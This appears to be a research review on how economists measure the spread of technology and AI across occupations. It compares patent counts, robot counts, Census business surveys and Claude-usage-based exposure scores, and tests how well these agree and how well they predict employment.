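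Kalyani and colleagues also separated jobs that develop or produce a technology from jobs that use it by looking for words such as "to design" near the technology's name. Jobs that use a technology spread across the country about two and a half times as fast as jobs that develop or produce it, which stay near the places where inventors filed the early patents. The word search classified only 63 to 68 percent of a test sample correctly. Such errors would normally make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference may be larger.

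The early jobs are also unusually skilled. About 57 percent are in occupations where a college degree is typical, and the share is still about 50 percent after 30 years. An early advertisement that mentions a technology may well be for someone to develop it, so it provides little evidence about use by ordinary workers.

Job advertisements also have limits as a measure of diffusion. They show which jobs employers want to fill, not which ones they fill or eliminate. Employers also stop mentioning a technology once everyone uses it, as with electricity, so a fall in mentions can mean that the technology has fully spread. Because the list of technologies starts from patents filed up to 2014, it leaves out unpatented technologies and more recent ones, including today's chatbots.

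### The stage that patents record

Kalyani and colleagues date a technology's emergence by a surge in patents, and that is when its jobs are most concentrated. A high patent count in a given year can therefore indicate a technology that has barely begun to spread, which is a further problem with "current diffusion". Diffusion accumulates as more people use a technology, whereas a yearly patent count measures new inventions, so inventors may file few patents on a machine that every factory already has.

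Researchers cannot estimate adoption from patents by assuming a standard delay, because the delays vary too much. Atkin et al. (2014) cite a study of 15 major technologies in which countries adopted them 45 years after invention on average, and another in which half of the large US iron and steel firms took more than ten years to adopt new types of furnace. Generative AI has spread much faster, according to Arnon's figures on its use at work.

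A patent count measures invention, and is better evidence of it than an expert's opinion. Owners put slightly more than half of company patents to some use, which partly supports the claim that patents reflect "technology maturity" but not the claim that they reflect "actual technology diffusion". Travel agents would have the same high score even if no travel agency had bought any of the patented tools.

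## Measuring adoption and use directly

Researchers can find out whether travel agencies have bought such tools by counting purchases, surveying firms and workers, or analysing records of what people do with the software. These indicators come closer to measuring diffusion than ratings or patent counts do. Few give a score for each occupation, and the best-known one that does, Anthropic's "observed exposure", relies partly on feasibility ratings.

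### Counting robots

The International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' trade body, publishes yearly counts of the industrial robots that factories install, by country and industry. These counts measure adoption because customers have bought the machines. Dividing the counts by an industry's workforce shows how far robots have spread there.

The robot counts aren't broken down by occupation. A welder and an accountant at the same car maker get the same figure, so economists mostly use the counts to compare industries or places. In their later work on robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo spread each industry's new robots across US local areas according to where its workers lived. If car makers add 50 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, an area with 20 percent of its workers in car making has an exposure of 10 robots per thousand workers, and an area with 2 percent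 has an exposure of 1. The area figures are estimates, because the calculation assumes car plants everywhere install robots at the same rate.

These statistics also cover only programmable machines that move along at least three axes. They leave out self-service tills, ticket machines and all software.

### How automated workers say their jobs are

O\*NET uses a single question to cover every kind of machine. Job holders rate how automated their current job is on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". Researchers can compare the resulting score for each occupation with its patent count or its automation probability from Frey and Osborne.

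Workers' answers to O\*NET's automation question describe the work that people still do. If machines take over most of a warehouse's packing, the remaining packers may handle only the awkward items by hand and truthfully answer that their job is hardly automated, while the packers who lost their jobs don't answer. O\*NET also updates each occupation only every few years, so the scores are a poor guide to a technology that spreads quickly.

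### Surveys of firms

The US Census Bureau asks firms about technology in two surveys. One of them, the Annual Business Survey, has included questions in some years about robots, specialised software and AI, and about firms' reasons for adopting them. It is detailed, but its results appear a year or more after the period they describe.

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) produces results every two weeks. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, explain that the Census Bureau divides about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys each business once every 12 weeks. Only about 10 percent responded between November 2025 and February 2026. That gave about 117,000 responses, but the results could still be biased if AI users are more willing than others to reply.

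The measured rate depends heavily on the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks in "producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, illustrates the difficulty with two businesses that use AI in different ways, one whose workers need it to make its products and one that has only automated its customer service.

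The Bureau then widened the question to cover "any of its business functions". The first survey with the new wording gave 17.3 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Most of the jump came from the wording. The question has stayed the same since then, so the later rise to 24.6 percent, in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, shows real growth.

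In October the wording changed again. Because of an executive order, the Census Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that the term used to be AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The next two surveys gave 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new term does not seem to have changed many answers.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison's average rates for the six surveys up to early October 2026 are 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21 and 24 percent for firms with fewer than 50. Rates also differ by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the spring 2026 rate at 39.7 percent in the information sector, which includes software and media companies, and about 14 percent in retail.

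Firms also predict their own adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that use at the end of June was in line with that. The following winter, firms' plans implied a rate of 22 percent within six months, and the rate in July 2026 was just under 22 percent. Exposure scores do not provide this kind of short-range forecast.

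The survey shows little about occupations. Among firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). A firm counts as a user even if most of its staff never use AI.

### Why the adoption rates disagree

Other sources give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census rate with the Real-Time Population Survey, in which about 41 percent of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms actively used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The payments company Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month, and its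 figure for September 2026 was 55.9 percent (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026).

| Who the figure covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks | about 10% |
| US businesses, late 2025 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | about 18% |
| The same businesses, weighted by employment | The same | 32% |
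| US workers, November 2025 | Generative AI for work | about 41% |
| Executives' firms in four countries | The executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Ramp's US business customers, September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |

These figures can all be right because they count different things. Weighting by employment gives large firms more influence. An employee can use a free chatbot at a firm that has not adopted AI, and Bonney and colleagues find both worker use without firm adoption and firm adoption without worker use. The Ramp figure covers only Ramp's customers, so the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overstates the figure's coverage when it describes the payments as those of "all businesses".

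None of the rates in the table measures how much people use AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked US workers about individual tasks. They found that people in many occupations use generative AI, but that in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers do. They also found that exposure scores explain some of the differences in adoption between occupations and tasks, but far from all.

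### Do feasibility scores predict adoption?

Researchers can test a feasibility score against adoption using a survey that records both people's occupations and their use of AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) does this with the European Working Conditions Survey. Interviewers questioned about 36,600 workers face to face in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. They asked whether people used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT and similar tools as examples.

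The exposure scores came from language models that applied the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues to the tasks in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. An occupation's score is the share of its workers whose jobs are in the most exposed fifth of all jobs.

Overall, 12 percent of workers used AI, with national shares ranging from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Use rose from 1.5 percent in the least exposed fifth of the workforce to nearly 25 percent in the most exposed fifth. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 10.1 percentage point rise in use.

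Part of this link exists because people in exposed occupations tend to be well educated and work at computers. Henseke's estimate falls to 6.6 points after adjusting for education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 points after also adjusting for industry, workplace size and employment status. The link is stronger among graduates, people whose work involves solving problems, and employees who have a say in how their workplace runs, but no stronger in large workplaces. Men used AI more than women (13.8 percent against 9.7 percent), and the gap was concentrated in the most exposed occupations.

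Meindl and colleagues treat expert ratings as measures of potential, but here such a rating also showed which groups were taking up a technology within two years of its release. It was a much weaker guide to whether an individual used AI, since about three-quarters of workers in the most exposed fifth did not.

The language models that produced these scores may have learned from reports of AI use, but Henseke found the same pattern with the human ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Workers' and firms' answers also agree. Across 303 combinations of industry and country, the correlation between the share of workers who use AI and the share of firms that do is 0.86.

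The survey question does not distinguish someone who tried ChatGPT once from someone who uses it all day, and it misses AI that runs in the background without workers knowing. The levels the survey recorded are also more than two years old.

Researchers could run the same test with patent counts in place of the exposure ratings. If patent counts were strongly linked to use after adjusting for education and industry, that would support Meindl and colleagues' claim about diffusion better than any argument about what patents document.

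### How Anthropic builds observed exposure

Chatbot logs record what people do with AI task by task, at a scale no survey can match. Anthropic publishes summaries of Claude use as the Anthropic Economic Index. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined this index with feasibility ratings into a score they call observed exposure, which they then compared with unemployment and hiring. They calculate it in four steps:

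1. Keep only the O\*NET tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible for a language model, either alone or with extra software.
2. Count a feasible task as covered if the Claude data from August and November 2025 contain enough work-related use of it.
3. Give a covered task full weight if people hand it over to Claude entirely, and half weight if they work on it together with Claude.
4. Average the results over the job's tasks, weighted by the share of working time each task takes.

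The table applies this to an invented office clerk.

| Task | Share of time | Rated feasible? | Enough Claude use? | How people use Claude | Adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data from forms | 40% | Yes | Yes | They hand the task over | 40 points |
| Drafting letters | 20% | Yes | Yes | They work together with it | 10 points |
| Checking invoices | 25% | Yes | No | – | 0 |
| Filing paper records | 15% | No | – | – | 0 |

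Feasible tasks take up 85 percent of the clerk's working time, but the clerk's observed exposure is 50 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorising drug refills for pharmacies, a task like checking invoices. Eloundou and colleagues rate refill authorisation as fully exposed, but it does not appear in Claude's logs.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers have 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations with zero observed exposure, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers.

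In computer and mathematical occupations as a group, language models could theoretically handle 94 percent of tasks, but observed exposure is 33 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. They suggest that weaknesses in the models, legal limits, missing software and the need for human checking may limit use.

The two percentages aren't quite comparable. Because joint work with Claude counts at half weight, an observed exposure of 33 percent means that covered tasks take up between 33 and 66 percent of working time. The 94 percent probably counts tasks that need extra software at full weight. If those tasks had the usual half weight, people would have to spend at least 88 percent of their time on tasks that a plain chatbot could speed up for the average to reach 94 percent. The 33 percent also excludes use of other companies' models. The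 61-point gap therefore overstates how much of AI's potential is unused.

### Where judgement enters

The first step makes observed exposure depend partly on the raters' judgement. If they had rated drafting letters infeasible, the clerk's score would fall from 50 to 40 percent even though people used Claude just as much. The ratings also concern the chatbots of 2023, whereas the use data come from models released much later, so a task that became feasible in between gets a zero however often people use Claude for it. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the ratings would benefit from an update.

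The filter removes little so far, because 97 percent of Claude use falls on tasks rated feasible. These usage figures are also good evidence for the ratings. Tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up account for 68 percent of use, although GPT-4, whose ratings the score appears to use, put only about 14 percent of all tasks in that class. But the filter guarantees some agreement between observed exposure and the original ratings, so that agreement is not an independent check on either.

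Massenkoff and McCrory also describe the usage threshold and the half weight as judgement calls. They tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This supports comparisons between jobs, but not a level such as 33 percent, which depends directly on both choices.

A January 2026 edition of Anthropic's index also measured job exposure, but it weighted each task by how often Claude succeeds at it, which the March score does not do. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported on a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, who estimated what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were systematically higher than their occupations' observed exposure. Anthropic takes this to mean that respondents use AI for more than the score captures. But the survey asked what AI could do, so the answers are another set of feasibility ratings, this time from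 workers.

### Whose conversations are in the logs

The June survey also shows how unusual Claude's users are. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4 percent of US employment, and only 12 percent were women. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measure such imbalances in the logs with a simple ratio:

representation = share of conversations / share of employment

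Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and, by Yin and Ogut's figures, 3.4 percent of employment, a ratio of about 9. They account for 52 percent of conversations that come through companies' own software, a ratio of about 15. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but account for 0.7 percent of conversations, a ratio of 0.08.

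To test whether this matters for research, Yin and Ogut ran the same regression with ten exposure scores built from Claude or Microsoft Copilot use. The regression compares employment in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, using 13.1 million yearly records of US workers from 2015 to 2024. The largest effect was 1.9 times the smallest. With the earliest consumer data from Claude, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.22 points with the latest data.

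When Yin and Ogut replaced consumer conversations with those from companies' software, the estimated effect changed from a significant loss of jobs to an insignificant gain. They also describe all ten main estimates as negative, which is hard to reconcile with that change because two of the ten scores come from company use. Their finding that the estimates vary in size is more dependable.

They correct for this by dividing each occupation's score by its representation ratio. The correction shrinks the estimated effect on employment by 42 percent for Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce. For the score modelled on Massenkoff and McCrory's, it shrinks the effect by 93 percent, and what remains is not distinguishable from zero. The most exposed occupations also change, from statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks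 and cashiers.

The correction moves large occupations up the ranking, because dividing by the ratio means multiplying by the occupation's share of employment. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that if a score consists only of conversation shares, the correction turns it into a measure of employment. Cashiers may therefore rank high partly because there are so many of them. The exercise shows that estimates depend on who uses the platform, but it doesn't establish which estimate is right.

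The bias may also be smaller in the score as Massenkoff and McCrory describe it. Once use of a task passes their threshold, further conversations add nothing, so a large number of programmers using Claude does not keep raising the programmers' score. The threshold increases the bias for occupations with few Claude users, because a task can stay at zero even if those few use Claude for it constantly.

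Anthropic's program assigns each conversation to the O\*NET task with the closest vector, much as researchers match patents to tasks, and it makes similar mistakes. Yin and Ogut cite work by Bick and colleagues on ChatGPT, where similar matching put more than 15 percent of conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations that include that task. The top 5 percent of tasks account for 57 percent of use in the chat data but 19 percent in the survey of workers.

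The logs also don't show a user's occupation. Managers made up 23 percent of the respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude for other kinds of work. If a manager has Claude write a program, the session counts towards the exposure of programmers.

### Use that leaves no trace, and jobs that do

Claude's logs cover only what people do with Claude. They leave out conversations with ChatGPT or Gemini, software that banks, insurers or factories run on their own systems, and physical machines. The Oxford workshop labelled the job of dishwasher automatable, and many restaurants have had dishwashing machines for decades, but the job's observed exposure in the logs is zero. Patents and robot counts do include physical equipment.

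Usage records are also weak evidence of whether AI replaces workers. Anthropic classes a conversation as automated if the user contributes little, as with the instruction "translate this document". The user might be a translator who now finishes sooner, a manager who would otherwise have hired a translator, or someone who would have done without a translation. The log would look the same in each case, but only the manager's request takes work away from a translator.

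Firms can report on replacement directly. In the Census supplement, 66 percent of firms using AI said they used it only to help with existing tasks. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number of them. When the Bureau asked how AI had affected total employment over six months, 2.3 percent of firms reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change.

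Firms' answers about AI use cover only what happens inside the firm. If a translation agency loses its customers to a chatbot, it may truthfully report that it doesn't use AI. The agency's former translators also disappear from the use data, which is why Yin and Ogut argue that platform logs are better at recording how AI helps current users than how it replaces workers.

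## Where the scores agree and disagree about the same jobs

Researchers can rank occupations by exposure using ratings, patent counts or records of use, then check whether the rankings match. They usually calculate a correlation, which is 1 if the two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. A high correlation means that the two scores pick out similar jobs, but both could still be wrong.

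The square of the correlation between two scores is the share of one score's variation across jobs that the other can account for. That share is 55 percent at a correlation of 0.74, 13 percent at 0.36, and 2 percent at 0.14.

### Patent counts against ratings

Meindl and colleagues compared their patent scores with five others. They separated fourth industrial revolution (4IR) patents from patents for older kinds of invention, and the two groups gave very different results.

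| Patent measure | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of 4IR patents | Felten index of AI exposure | 0.58 |
| 4IR share of all patents near the job | Felten index of AI exposure | 0.74 |
| Number of 4IR patents | Suitability for machine learning | 0.36 |
| Number of 4IR patents | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | −0.13 |
| Number of non-4IR patents | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | 0.50 |
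| Number of non-4IR patents | McKinsey's automation potential | 0.64 |
| Either number | Webb's AI-patent score | None |

The Felten index, which rates how ten AI applications relate to the abilities a job needs, matches the 4IR share better than the 4IR count. The share and the count can differ widely. Lawyers, for example, have a low count and a high share because their tasks resemble few patents of any kind, but many of those few concern information technology. Meindl and colleagues interpret the share as what 4IR technology could do or support, and the count as what it can do already. A simpler explanation for the 0.74 match between the Felten index and the share is that desk jobs resemble few machinery patents, and the Felten index rates verbal work highest.

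The correlation between 4IR patent exposure and Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities is weak (−0.13) because two groups of jobs offset each other. Both groups have high probabilities, but clerical jobs in finance and administration have many 4IR patents, while manual jobs in transport, farming, manufacturing and construction have few 4IR patents and many older ones. Meindl and colleagues suspect that the Oxford specialists were extrapolating from earlier waves of automation, which mostly affected less educated workers.

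They also found a correlation of only 0.08 between Frey and Osborne's probabilities and the suitability scores, although both are meant to measure what machines could eventually do. Each of these two ratings correlates more strongly with one of the patent counts than with the other rating, so the indicators don't group neatly by whether they are based on ratings or patents.

Meindl and colleagues treat McKinsey's scores as an estimate of what firms might actually automate by 2030. The scores' correlation of 0.64 with older patents may overstate the relationship, because the chart groups 545 jobs into 25 averages and its caption doesn't make clear whether the correlation was calculated from the jobs or the averages. The relationship with 4IR patents is curved, with McKinsey's scores lowest for jobs with a medium to high count of these patents and higher again for jobs with the highest counts,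 such as administrative support and sales.

They conclude from this that near-term automation may come mostly from non-4IR technologies. That is a problem for their claim about diffusion. If a high 4IR count meant that digital tools had already spread through a job, near-term automation should rise with the count, but over most of the range it doesn't.

The missing correlation with Webb's AI score is a bigger problem, because Meindl and colleagues class both their score and Webb's as measures of "current diffusion". They suggest that the scores differ because they match patents to tasks differently, cover different technologies, and combine tasks into a job score differently. They did not test these reasons separately, but they compared Webb's scores with the parts of their own that cover only AI or software, and again found no strong correlation. This suggests that the choice of technology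 is not the whole explanation, and that the matching and combining steps matter too.

Their figures for Webb's other scores are unclear. The only correlation reported in the text is a slight one between Webb's software score and older patents, but the chart's caption lists correlations as strong as 0.71 and −0.84.

### Four groups of jobs

Meindl and colleagues used the weak correlation with suitability for machine learning to sort jobs into four groups by whether each score is above or below its average.

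| Suitability for machine learning | 4IR patents | Examples | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Many | Banking, sales, travel and tourism | Under strong pressure to change now |
| High | Few | Early childhood services, lodging, human resources management | Will change once more technology exists |
| Low | Many | Programming, infrastructure planning, marketing communications | Have changed already, or gain from better tools and new tasks |
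| Low | Few | Construction, maintenance, performing arts | Little affected |

The scheme treats suitability as potential and patents as diffusion, so a job's group indicates how far automation has progressed in it. The data support sorting jobs into these groups better than they support reading the groups as stages of progress. With a correlation of 0.36, and assuming bell-shaped distributions, about 62 percent of jobs would fall into the two groups where the scores agree, compared with 50 percent if the scores were unrelated. Small shifts in the dividing lines could also move many jobs between groups, because the suitability scores are bunched closely around their average.

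Meindl and colleagues did not compare employment, wages or the use of technology between the four groups. Their only evidence over time is that 4IR scores have grown faster since 2001 in the two groups with few patents. That fits the idea that the relevant inventions for lodging and human resources jobs are still to come, but scores also grew faster for construction and maintenance jobs, which the scheme classes as "little affected". That label also applies only to 4IR technology, since many older patents relate to construction jobs.

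Jobs with low suitability and many patents are the hardest to interpret, because a job that technology has already disrupted and a job that gains from better tools would have the same two scores. Meindl and colleagues expect less pressure on these jobs because their tasks "might not become obsolete as quickly". Programming is one of their examples, yet computer programmers now have the highest observed exposure in Anthropic's data. The low suitability rating dates from before language models could write much code.

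### Seven scores side by side

Steele and Cruz compared six published scores and one of their own, which they built from a week of Claude queries and three months of ChatGPT use. They converted all seven to a common scale and plotted every pair.

Two pairs of scores agree well. Their own score correlates at 0.89 with Anthropic's observed exposure, which is unsurprising because both use Claude data from 2025. The Felten index agrees with the ratings that Eloundou and colleagues obtained from GPT-4. Webb's AI-patent score, the suitability scores and Frey and Osborne's probabilities agree very little with one another or with the newer scores.

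| Score | Two highest-ranked jobs | Exposure as pay rises |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters | Falls steeply |
| Suitability for machine learning | Mechanical drafters, morticians | Stays flat |
| Webb's AI patents | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians | Rises |
| Felten index | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners | Rises most steeply |
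| Eloundou and colleagues | Telephone operators, telemarketers | Rises |
| Claude and ChatGPT use | Data warehousing specialists, business intelligence analysts | Rises |

Readers of this table could conclude that AI threatens low-paid workers or high-paid workers, depending on which score they use. The scores can disagree just as much about a single job. Insurance underwriters come second on Frey and Osborne's list, but they are among the 20 least exposed occupations in the study that matched tasks to AI patents from 2015 to 2020.

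Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, found a similar divide between old and new scores. Schaal had three language models rate O\*NET tasks on four properties that should make them easier or harder to automate, such as how much training data exists and how much of the skill is hard to put into words. The resulting index correlates at 0.72 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which Schaal takes as validation of using AI to rate jobs. The correlation does show that the ranking stays similar under a completely different prompt, but language models read the same task descriptions in both studies, and a shared misunderstanding would also raise the correlation. The three models' ratings of the same tasks correlate with one another at 0.60 to 0.81, so 0.72 is about as close as two models come when they answer identical questions.

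Schaal reports a correlation of only 0.31 between the Webb and Felten scores, and negative links between the new index and the Felten index, the suitability scores and Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The negative links come from a regression that also includes the Eloundou score, which overlaps with the Felten index. The Felten index's negative coefficient therefore reflects only the part of the index that doesn't overlap with that score, and it doesn't contradict Steele and Cruz's finding that the Felten and Eloundou scores agree.

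### Year, technology, unit and stage

The most obvious explanation for these gaps is that the scores date from different times. Frey and Osborne assumed that creative and social work would resist automation, and the 2018 suitability rubric gave lower scores to tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, which later ratings generally don't do. Schaal finds that scores from neighbouring years resemble each other most. But most of the newer scores also concern the same technology, language models.

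*Global Automation Atlas* helps to separate age from the technology covered. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model classify 18,797 O\*NET tasks in 124 countries. For each task and country, the model judged how much of the work current technology could take over from people at a reasonable cost, what kind of technology would do it, and whether AI would be central. The overall result covers every kind of automation, from payroll software to robots, and researchers can also look at one kind at a time. For American occupations, the choice makes a large difference:

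| Older score | Correlation with overall exposure | Correlation with the matching kind of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Webb's robot patents | 0.05 | 0.72 (machines doing physical work) |
| Felten index | 0.10 | 0.61 (AI is central) |
| Eloundou and colleagues, γ from GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.78 (software that assesses or transforms information) |
| Frey and Osborne | 0.45 | The same, because they rated automation in general |

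Frey and Osborne's probabilities are the oldest scores in the table, but they agree best with the 2026 overall exposure scores. The language-model ratings of Eloundou and colleagues are ten years newer and agree only half as well, though the agreement improves when the comparison covers the same technology. Differences in technology therefore explain more of the disagreement here than differences in age.

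Webb's other two scores fit less well. Garg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between Webb's AI score and overall exposure, this time averaged across countries and weighted by the size of their economies. For American jobs, Webb's software score correlates negatively with exposure to software (−0.33) and positively with exposure to physical machines (0.37). Garg and colleagues explain that software patents often describe industrial control systems. A researcher who used this score to study office programs would be measuring something closer to factory automation.

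These comparisons also have a weakness, because the Atlas is a set of ratings by a language model. A second model's ratings of whether a task is exposed matched the Atlas in only 75 percent of cases.

The Atlas also shows that one scoring method can rank the same jobs differently in different places. The rank correlation with the American order of occupations is 0.95 for the typical high-income country but 0.76 in low-income countries. In low-income countries, 43 percent of all task classifications change from exposed to not exposed when the model scores tasks under local conditions instead of American ones.

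The Felten index and the Eloundou scores agree well even though the first rates abilities and the second rates tasks, so the unit that researchers rate seems to matter less than one might expect. The task weights matter even less. When Steele and Cruz recalculated the suitability scores with equal weights for all tasks instead of importance weights, the new scores had a correlation of 0.986 with the originals.

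Scores based on very broad categories of work blur the differences between jobs. OpenAI had published ChatGPT use for only 41 general work activities, and the ChatGPT half of Steele and Cruz's score ranges from 27 to 40 percent. The Claude half, which starts from 17,659 tasks, ranges from 5 to 62 percent. Some of the difference between these ranges comes from the exposure percentages that Steele and Cruz assigned by hand to heavily and lightly used activities.

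Meindl and colleagues emphasise the remaining cause, which is the stage of a technology that each score measures, such as invention or feasibility. Correlations between scores are a poor test of this explanation. Webb's robot patents record inventions and the Atlas ratings record feasibility, yet they agree closely about physical work. Webb's AI patents don't agree at all with the 4IR patents, although both record inventions. A patent score can therefore match or fail to match a rating for reasons unrelated to how far the technology has spread.

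Routine office work offers one clear sign of a gap between potential and use. Steele and Cruz grouped jobs by the interests they suit, and their usage score closely follows the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues in every group except this one, where the ratings are high but people hand relatively few of the tasks to Claude or ChatGPT.

Ratings that don't come from patents can also correlate with adoption. Across 23 European countries, Garg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between their scores for physical automation in manufacturing and the share of manufacturing firms that use industrial robots. This compares countries, not jobs, and richer countries may have both higher scores and a larger share of firms using robots.

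### Three jobs on six lists

The next table compares telemarketers, lawyers and wastewater treatment operators on six scores. Steele and Cruz list the two highest-ranked jobs on each measure, so a dash means only that the job is not one of them.

| Score and its range | Telemarketers | Lawyers | Wastewater treatment operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probability (0.003 to 0.99) | 0.99, the highest | Low, like most jobs for graduates | – |
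| Felten index (−2.67 to 1.53) | – | Among the highest | – |
| Eloundou automation score (0 to 0.84) | Second highest | – | – |
| Webb's AI patents (0 to 1.49) | – | – | 1.49, the highest |
| 4IR patents (2.58 to 6.13) | 5.77, tied for tenth | 3.84, in the lowest fifth | 4.53, near the middle |
| Claude and ChatGPT use (15.8 to 49.8) | – | – | – |

Telemarketers score near the top in the specialists' ratings, GPT-4's ratings and the patent count, probably for different reasons. Steele and Cruz point out that reading sales scripts is very formulaic work, which suits Frey and Osborne's model. A language model can write and speak the script. Inventors have filed many 4IR patents that resemble corresponding with customers, an activity that scores 5.54. When scores built in such different ways agree, the case for calling a job exposed is stronger, but none of them measures how many call centres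 have replaced their staff.

Lawyers score high on the Felten index, which counts verbal ability as exposure, and low on Frey and Osborne's measure, which counts persuasion and negotiation as protection. Their 4IR patent count is low partly because few inventions resemble negotiation. "Resolving conflicts and negotiating with others" has the lowest average of all O\*NET's broad activities, 3.82, almost the same as the lawyers' score. Meindl and colleagues' distinction between count and share implies that lawyers would rise a long way if the score measured the 4IR share of the patents linked to their work instead.

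Wastewater operators rank high on Webb's patent score but only average on the 4IR patent score. Steele and Cruz explain Webb's ranking by the kind of invention that people patent, since developers are more likely to patent hardware than chatbots. That accounts for the high rank on Webb's score but not the average 4IR score, because the 4IR fields also include sensors and connected equipment. The way the scores combine tasks may explain part of the difference. In Webb's score, one or two tasks with a very common verb and noun can raise the score of the whole job, while the logarithms in the 4IR score reduce the effect of any single heavily patented task.

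### Averaging the scores

Because the scores disagree this much, Steele and Cruz average them to give people choosing a career a single signal. They leave out Anthropic's observed exposure because it nearly duplicates their own score, and Frey and Osborne's probabilities because these are the oldest and most anomalous. They convert the other five to standard deviations above or below the mean and take the simple average.

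Averaging the five scores would remove real differences between them along with some of the errors, because the scores measure different things: how well a task suits machine learning, how closely AI relates to abilities, how much of a job a language model could do, what inventors have patented, and what people ask chatbots. Averaging makes sense when several scores are imperfect measurements of one quantity, because their separate errors partly cancel. For example, averaging the answers of nine language models to the same question gives a steadier ranking than using one model.

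Webb's score for the wastewater operator is 1.49, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean (the mean is 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.29). This adds 0.74 to an average of five standardized scores. If the other four scores were each 0.92 standard deviations below the mean, the average would be zero. A job with the mean score on all five measures would also average zero, even though its scores would agree and the operator's would differ widely.

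The average therefore has no unit. A value of +0.5 means that a job scores somewhat higher than other jobs on this particular mixture of scores, not that AI can do half of the job or that half of its workers use AI. A different mixture would change the job's position. Three of the five scores concern abilities or tasks that suit today's AI, so the mixture leans towards office and professional work. Exposure on this average rises modestly with pay, but the score that falls most steeply with pay is one of those left out.

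Steele and Cruz tested whether leaving out Frey and Osborne's probabilities mattered by adding them back in, and report that the recommendations stayed much the same. They show this for six broad interest categories, of which hands-on jobs have the lowest average score and routine office jobs the highest. A single occupation's score can change much more than a category's average, as the wastewater operator's would if Webb's score were dropped.

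A simple average also gives more influence to whichever score varies most, unless researchers standardise the scores first. Steele and Cruz standardise the five scores but not the Claude and ChatGPT halves of their own score. The Claude half has a standard deviation of 10.8 percentage points and the ChatGPT half has one of 2.2, so a job's rank on their score depends mostly on Claude use, even though far more people use ChatGPT.

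## Testing the scores against later employment and wages

Comparing two scores can show whether they rank jobs similarly, but testing whether either predicted anything requires records of employment and pay. In a back-test, economists take a score from one year and look at what happened to the scored jobs afterwards. Several scores are now old enough for this. But employment also depends on prices, adoption and demand, so a poor result may not be due to a flaw in the score.

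### Expert ratings and the years that followed

Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's probabilities against the growth of US occupations between 2013 and 2018. They compared the probabilities with the classification labour economists already used, which sorts work into four groups by whether it is routine or non-routine and manual or mental. Coelli and Borland assigned occupations to these groups using ten broad categories, so office administration and sales jobs, for instance, all count as routine mental work.

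Frey and Osborne's 702 probabilities no longer helped to forecast which occupations would grow once the four groups were taken into account. In an invented example, data entry keyers have a probability of 0.99 and file clerks 0.75, and both jobs shrink by 10 percent, while nursing, at 0.01, grows by 10 percent. The probabilities predict growth here only because they separate the two office jobs from nursing, and the label "routine" does that just as well. The keyers' higher probability adds nothing, because their job shrinks no faster than the clerks'.

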